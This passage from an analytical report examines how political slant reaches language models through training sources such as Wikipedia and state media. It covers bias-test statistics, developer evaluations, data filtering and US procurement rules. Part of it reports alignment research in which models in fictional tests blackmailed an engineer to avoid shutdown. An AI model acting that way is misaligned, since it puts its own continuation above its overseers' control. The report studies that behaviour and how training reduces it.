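Suppose a developer puts the same prompts to the model trained on the old snapshot and the model trained on the new one. For each pair of answers, a judge who doesn't know which is which picks the one more favourable to a certain political party. If nothing has changed, the new model should win about 50% of the pairs. The number of prompts needed to detect a true win rate of *p* is:

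n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the tests in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it will detect a real shift of that size four times out of five. For a win rate of 55%, the calculation is:

n = [(0.98 + 0.418) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
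| 62% | 134 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. A test with 134 prompts reliably detects only shifts of about 12 points or more. It would miss a true win rate of 55% about four times out of five, so a result of "no significant change" from such a test does not rule out a smaller shift.

The same formula applies when the two answers come from one model and argue for opposite sides. In practice, three problems increase the number of prompts:

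- Judges make mistakes. If a judge is right 85% of the time, a true win rate of 60% will look like 57%, and the test needs about 400 prompts instead of 194.
- Answers about the same topic tend to shift together. With *m* prompts per topic and a correlation of *r* between them, the total has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. Ten prompts per topic and a correlation of 0.1 would raise 780 to about 1,480.
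- Testing many combinations produces false alarms. The 16 languages and 14 topics that Amayuelas and colleagues used make 224 combinations, so about 11 would appear to have shifted by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises 194 prompts to about 510 per combination, or 114,000 in all.

That last figure is high but feasible, since Greene and Shapiro collected nearly 90,000 answers for their audit of Kremlin propaganda.

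### What developers' own tests measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
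- covering only one side;
- refusing without good reason.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. That figure is a share of all answers, including those on nonpolitical topics such as recipes, so it is weak evidence of how often political answers are biased. The test also leaves out web search, which is the fastest way for a changed page to reach users.

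Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views and whether the model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for equal helpfulness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

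Some of these results depend on which model does the grading. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most as graders about Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

The 1,350 pairs are enough to detect an overall shift of about four points in a win rate, but they cover 150 topics, with nine pairs each. If a judge picked the better-served side in each pair, eight of the nine would have to favour the same side for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pressure on a source usually concerns one topic, so it could easily go unnoticed.

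Both companies concentrated on US politics, and Anthropic's test depends on opposing pairs. A question about China's legislature or a restaurant chain's eggs has no natural counterpart. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to measuring valence. It asks a model to argue both for and against matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and compares the rhetoric and framing, but this also requires a suitable match.

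Neither company's 2025 test traces a slant to a particular source, such as an encyclopedia or news archive, and no developer appears to have published a test that does. Anthropic's September 2026 system card again covers political even-handedness. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data among the training data, but does not name any specific corpus.

The scores also mix the effects of the sources with the effects of everything the developer did afterwards. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and found that the standing instructions it gives the model can make a substantial difference. A model could therefore score well even if its sources had become more slanted.

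A developer would have to combine several checks to trace a slant to its source. It could find the topics on which a new model's answers have shifted, identify the sources that supply most of the text on those topics, and use data attribution to narrow the list. It could then train small models with and without each remaining source and compare their answers.

### Telling pressure from correction

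A developer could trace a shift towards or away from any party to particular edits and still not know whether they resulted from pressure. A senator's article may become harsher between two snapshots because a campaign targeted her or because a court convicted her of fraud. It may become kinder because her staff removed criticism or because an editor deleted a false accusation.

Croatian Wikipedia shows how an automatic alarm could mislead developers. Its nationalist administrators lost control between 2019 and 2022, and an alarm that compared snapshots from those two years would flag an organised group making many changes in one political direction. A developer that responded by keeping the 2019 text would preserve the nationalists' distortions.

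Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, give several innocent reasons why a controversy might disappear from an article. Editors may have moved it to its own page, removed it until someone finds better sources, or reverted it because the person who added it was banned. The subjects editors choose are also weak evidence of their politics, since surveys have found only a weak link between the political topics people edit and their own views. Most of this advice makes it harder to accuse Wikipedia of bias, which suits the Foundation, but the individual points are sound.

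*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes two test cases that show what reviewers need to look for. In one, an account with ties to a drug company rewords an antitrust fine as a "negotiated agreement". The new wording sounds reasonable, and the main clue is who made the edit. In the other, an automatic filter flags an accurate, properly sourced edit about a cartel, and the right response is to leave the edit in place.

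The best available test compares a change to an article with the published sources. If, for example, reliable outlets reported a senator's conviction before editors added it, the edit reflects events. If the article changed while the coverage stayed the same, a reviewer should check whether the editors corrected an old imbalance or created a new one. Johnson and colleagues also suggest comparing an article's tone with that of the sources it cites. Both comparisons fail when a government controls the sources too.

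Edits that result from pressure may still be accurate. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are an organised group with a cause, but their edits may be true and belong in the articles. A politician's threat could lead editors to fix a real mistake. Evidence of threats, hidden payments or sockpuppets can establish that somebody applied pressure, but a developer deciding whether to use the new text also needs to know whether it is more accurate and better balanced than the old. Software can find the passages to compare, but when good sources disagree about a current controversy, informed people may read the same two versions and disagree about which is better.

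## How developers can limit the effect, and at what cost

A developer can limit how much a disputed text affects its model without deciding who is right. It can do this when it assembles the training data, during post-training, or when the finished model looks up pages. Every measure has drawbacks, and developers have published almost no evidence of how well any of them works against political pressure on reference sources.

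### Waiting for edits to settle

Security researchers have warned that a false edit can end up in a snapshot even if editors remove it within minutes. Using an old snapshot doesn't remove such an edit, so the developer has to compare the snapshot with each article's later history and drop any text that editors removed soon after the snapshot was taken.

Suppose each of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles contained a false sentence for eight hours a year, as the article on the World Cup referee may have done in July 2026. A snapshot taken at any moment would then include about 6,400 false sentences (7,000,000 × 8 / 8,760). A developer could remove all of them by waiting 30 days after the snapshot and dropping every sentence that editors had deleted by then. The developer would miss a month of recent events, but only if it would otherwise have used a brand-new snapshot. Ai2 would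 have lost nothing, since the snapshot it used for Olmo 3 was already years old.

Text can also stay unchanged because administrators have blocked everyone who objects to it. Croatian Wikipedia's nationalists kept control for years, so a 30-day wait would have made little difference there. The rule also favours people who delete text. If a senator's supporters keep removing an accurate paragraph about her conviction, the paragraph may never last 30 days.

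Mixing snapshots from several dates also limits the effect of short campaigns. A sentence that appears in one of four yearly snapshots gets a quarter of the exposure of a sentence that appears in all four. But a recent correction also appears in only one snapshot, while the error it replaced appears in three. Models already favor outdated text by accident. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a 2023 snapshot best matched Wikipedia's 2019 wording.

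### Capping one source's share of a topic

In the earlier example of a border dispute, one news agency supplied 5,000 of the 25,000 documents on the subject, or 20%. To bring a source's share down to a cap of *c*, a developer keeps this many of its documents:

documents kept = documents from everyone else × c / (1 − c)

If the developer caps the agency's share of the documents on the dispute at 10%, it keeps about 2,200 of the agency's documents (20,000 × 0.1 / 0.9) and loses 11% of all its text on the dispute. That loss is probably acceptable.

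In a data void, the same cap removes nearly all the material on a subject. If a state broadcaster supplies 950 of the 1,000 documents, the developer can keep only about six of them, and the model learns almost nothing about the subject, true or false. The developer could instead keep all 950 and repeat the other 50, but it would have to include each of those 171 times. The Latvian company Tilde set a limit of 2.5 appearances per document for its model TildeOpen, because the risk of memorisation rises at three or four.

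A cap also works only if the developer can recognise the source. Waight and colleagues traced 12% of the pages with Chinese government wording to known government or news sites, so a cap on those sites would miss most of these pages. The developer would have to group documents by shared wording instead, which takes much more computation.

### Adding independent text in thin languages

When most of the text in a language comes from a few outlets, adding other sources is better than deleting the little text there is, but it takes a lot of new text. FineWeb has about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, and roughly 11% come from outlets that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* classifies as controlled. Halving that share without deleting anything would require another 166,000 pages from other sources. A newspaper that published 20 articles a day would need almost 23 years to publish that many.

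Repeating the existing text is much cheaper, and it can improve a model's command of the language. Tilde trained its model on Latvian text 2.35 times on average. In a small test described in *TildeOpen LLM*, professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in the model's Latvian, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. Tilde credits its overall approach to sampling, which included repetition. But repetition increases state and independent text in the same proportion, so it doesn't reduce slant.

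Translating independent journalism from other languages would add viewpoints, though not local ones. Tilde's researchers noticed that American exam questions keep their American cultural context when translated, and American news would presumably do the same.

### TildeOpen's filters on Russian text

TildeOpen is also the best-documented attempt to filter state propaganda out of training data. The model has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Its developers used two filters:

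- The domain filter applied to every language. It removed all pages from sites on public blacklists and on Tilde's own lists, which included outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network.
- The topic filter applied only to Russian. Software sorted the remaining documents into 200 clusters according to which words tended to occur together. The team then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which came to about 5% of Russian documents.

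The team's main reason for the topic filter is Russian law. Most Russian text online comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison, and where a December 2022 law extended the ban on "LGBT propaganda". The team argues that text on these subjects shows what the state permits rather than what Russians would otherwise write. It also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time, though that figure depends heavily on which questions NewsGuard asked.

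The argument about Russian law is good, but the filter removes text by subject rather than viewpoint, so an exiled newspaper's report on the killings at Bucha could easily land in the same cluster as the Kremlin's denials and be removed with them. The team accepts that it may have lost cultural nuance, for example from forums. The team also writes that its other languages come from media environments where many viewpoints can appear. That is hard to reconcile with the 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish in the training data, given how many journalists Turkey has jailed.

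Nobody knows whether the filters worked, because Tilde did not test the model for political bias and had too little computing power to train a second version without the filters. Tilde's researchers warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. The topic filter may itself have created a data void, since a model with little Russian text about the war must rely on what it learned in other languages or on whatever page it retrieves.

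Tilde calls its domain restrictions "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". This is debatable, because the EU's sanctions ban broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and it isn't clear that training a model on archived copies counts as either. If Tilde is right, European and Latvian officials decided which sites its model could learn from. A developer in Moscow or Beijing could give the same reason for following its own government's list.

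The EU's list is easier to defend than most because it is public and people can challenge it in court. The EU's General Court upheld the measures against RT France in July 2022. Public access and court review make the procedure more trustworthy, but a developer still has to judge whether each site belongs on the list. Tilde also chose to use the topic filter, which no law required.

### Whether post-training removes inherited slant

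A developer might hope to correct any slant in post-training instead. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant evidence in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of three open models and used two language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
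|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, comparisons of replies | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The last two rows are post-training data. They contain less political text than the pretraining data, but it leans further left.

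The researchers then checked whether the models' opinions matched the text. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they scored a set of documents as:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 0.5. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, and put each statement to a model 2,160 times in varied wording. The models' scores and the documents' scores had an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training as it did afterwards, only less consistently.

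This is good evidence that ordinary post-training does not remove a political slant. It is weaker evidence that each model got its slant from its own training data, because the four pretraining collections were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's answers correlate at 0.92 with its own training text, and that text correlates at 0.96 with another collection, the answers must correlate at 0.77 or more with the collection the model never saw. Different teams had filtered the four collections in different ways, yet all four leaned in the same direction on every issue, which suggests that the differences in filtering did not change the direction of the slant.

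Ceron and colleagues did not test post-training designed to remove a slant. Ai2's example conversations leaned further left than its web pages, so there was no reason to expect them to move the model towards the centre. The study also measured agreement with policy statements in English. Post-training might have a different effect on how favourably a model describes a particular government or company.

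Anthropic's research on misbehaviour suggests when corrective training might fail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests with fictional scenarios in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think older Claude models failed these tests mainly because safety training had covered conversations but not situations where a model acts on its own, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

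Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar tests reduced its failure rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas produced about the same improvement. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broad audit of other behaviour than models trained on imitations of the test.

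None of this research concerned politics, but if political slant behaves similarly, a model trained on balanced answers about American senators may score well on an even-handedness test and still give the same answers about Turkmenistan as before. Inherited slant would survive mostly on obscure subjects and in smaller languages, where a single source can also most easily dominate the training text. Teaching the model why balance matters, with varied examples, would be more promising than training it on the test questions.

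Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good results. That stage also rewarded harmless behaviour, reinforcing the documents. By contrast, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary post-training erased the advantage of documents about compassion for animals, but their post-training had nothing to do with animals. A slant from an encyclopedia might therefore fade under unrelated post-training and last where post-training happens to reinforce it.

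The same post-training can also produce different results depending on the text a model was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, then gave them the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Unlike Wikipedia articles, those documents were written to shape a model's character, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reference text has such an effect.

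In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and sees results that outsiders don't, but this is a general remark about a research agenda, not a measurement of political slant. A developer should at least test for slant in languages and on subjects that its post-training did not cover.

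### Blocklists, visible sources and disclosure

Blocking a site from retrieval works immediately and requires no training, but choosing which sites to block is difficult. In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' study of questions about Latvia's election, the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile state sources, so blocking it would have changed little. Blocking RT and TASS as well would remove far more, but it would make it harder for the chatbot to tell a journalist what the Russian government is claiming.

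A better rule for such outlets is to use them only as evidence of what their government says, and to tell the user that this is all they show. Claude did this when GDI asked it about the village of Volnoye. The answer becomes a little longer, but the user can judge the claim. Naming the outlet may not be enough, since many users won't know who controls it. The rule works only for pages the chatbot retrieves.

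If developers disclosed their training data, outsiders could at least look for dominant sources. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the European Commission asks developers to name the web domains from which their crawlers took the most text. Large companies list the top 10% of domains, and smaller ones list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

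An outsider could use such a list to check whether a developer's crawler had collected a lot of text from Xinhua or Grokipedia. The list doesn't have to give the amount of text from each domain, its subjects, or how often the model trained on it. A site that supplies most of the text on an obscure subject may be too small to appear, and copies of government text appear under the names of the sites that copied it. For public collections that others compiled, the developer names the collection but not every site in it. Tilde did no crawling of its own, and its paper names collections such as FineWeb 2 and CulturaX. Waight and colleagues found Chinese government wording in CulturaX.

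More detailed disclosure would help researchers, but campaigners could also use it to choose which sites to influence. A developer could reduce that risk by waiting until after training to publish each source's share of the training data on each broad topic, when it is too late for campaigners to change what that model learned from.

### Political demands on the developer

Caps, filters and post-training all require someone at the company to decide what balance looks like, and a government can pressure that person directly. The US government has done so as a customer. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are politically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the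 user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), new contracts for language models must require compliance, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about:

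- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect accuracy;
- the results of political bias tests;
- features that make a model cite its sources;
- changes made to comply with another government's rules.

Much of this is reasonable, and some of it would help outsiders too. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the memo reads like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts, although David Sacks, the White House adviser who had attacked Wikipedia, had said the order was mainly aimed at diversity programmes. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

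But the rules could also discourage developers from limiting slant. Capping a newspaper's share of the training data or deleting a cluster of documents is a deliberate choice that an official could call ideological, while a developer that trains on whatever the web contains has not intentionally encoded anything. The question about other governments' rules would cover a filter like Tilde's, so a company that sells in both Europe and the United States might have to follow a European blacklist and then justify it to the US government.

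Agencies were still putting the order into practice in autumn 2026. The Department of Energy had issued instructions in May in its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, met more resistance to its draft contract clause. A trade group objected that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" because many of them resell models that other companies built (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

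GSA then removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. The final version asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. It still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found this term alarmingly vague. McSherry supports testing models for bias but fears that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the company.

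The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo that calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies sample contract language, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Its departments can adapt the wording to each purchase, so the memo's effect will depend largely on the officials who write and enforce the contracts. An official who thinks a model relies too much on a particular newspaper could ask the vendor to lower that newspaper's cap, without having to persuade Wikipedia's editors to downgrade it. A vendor that refused could lose the contract.
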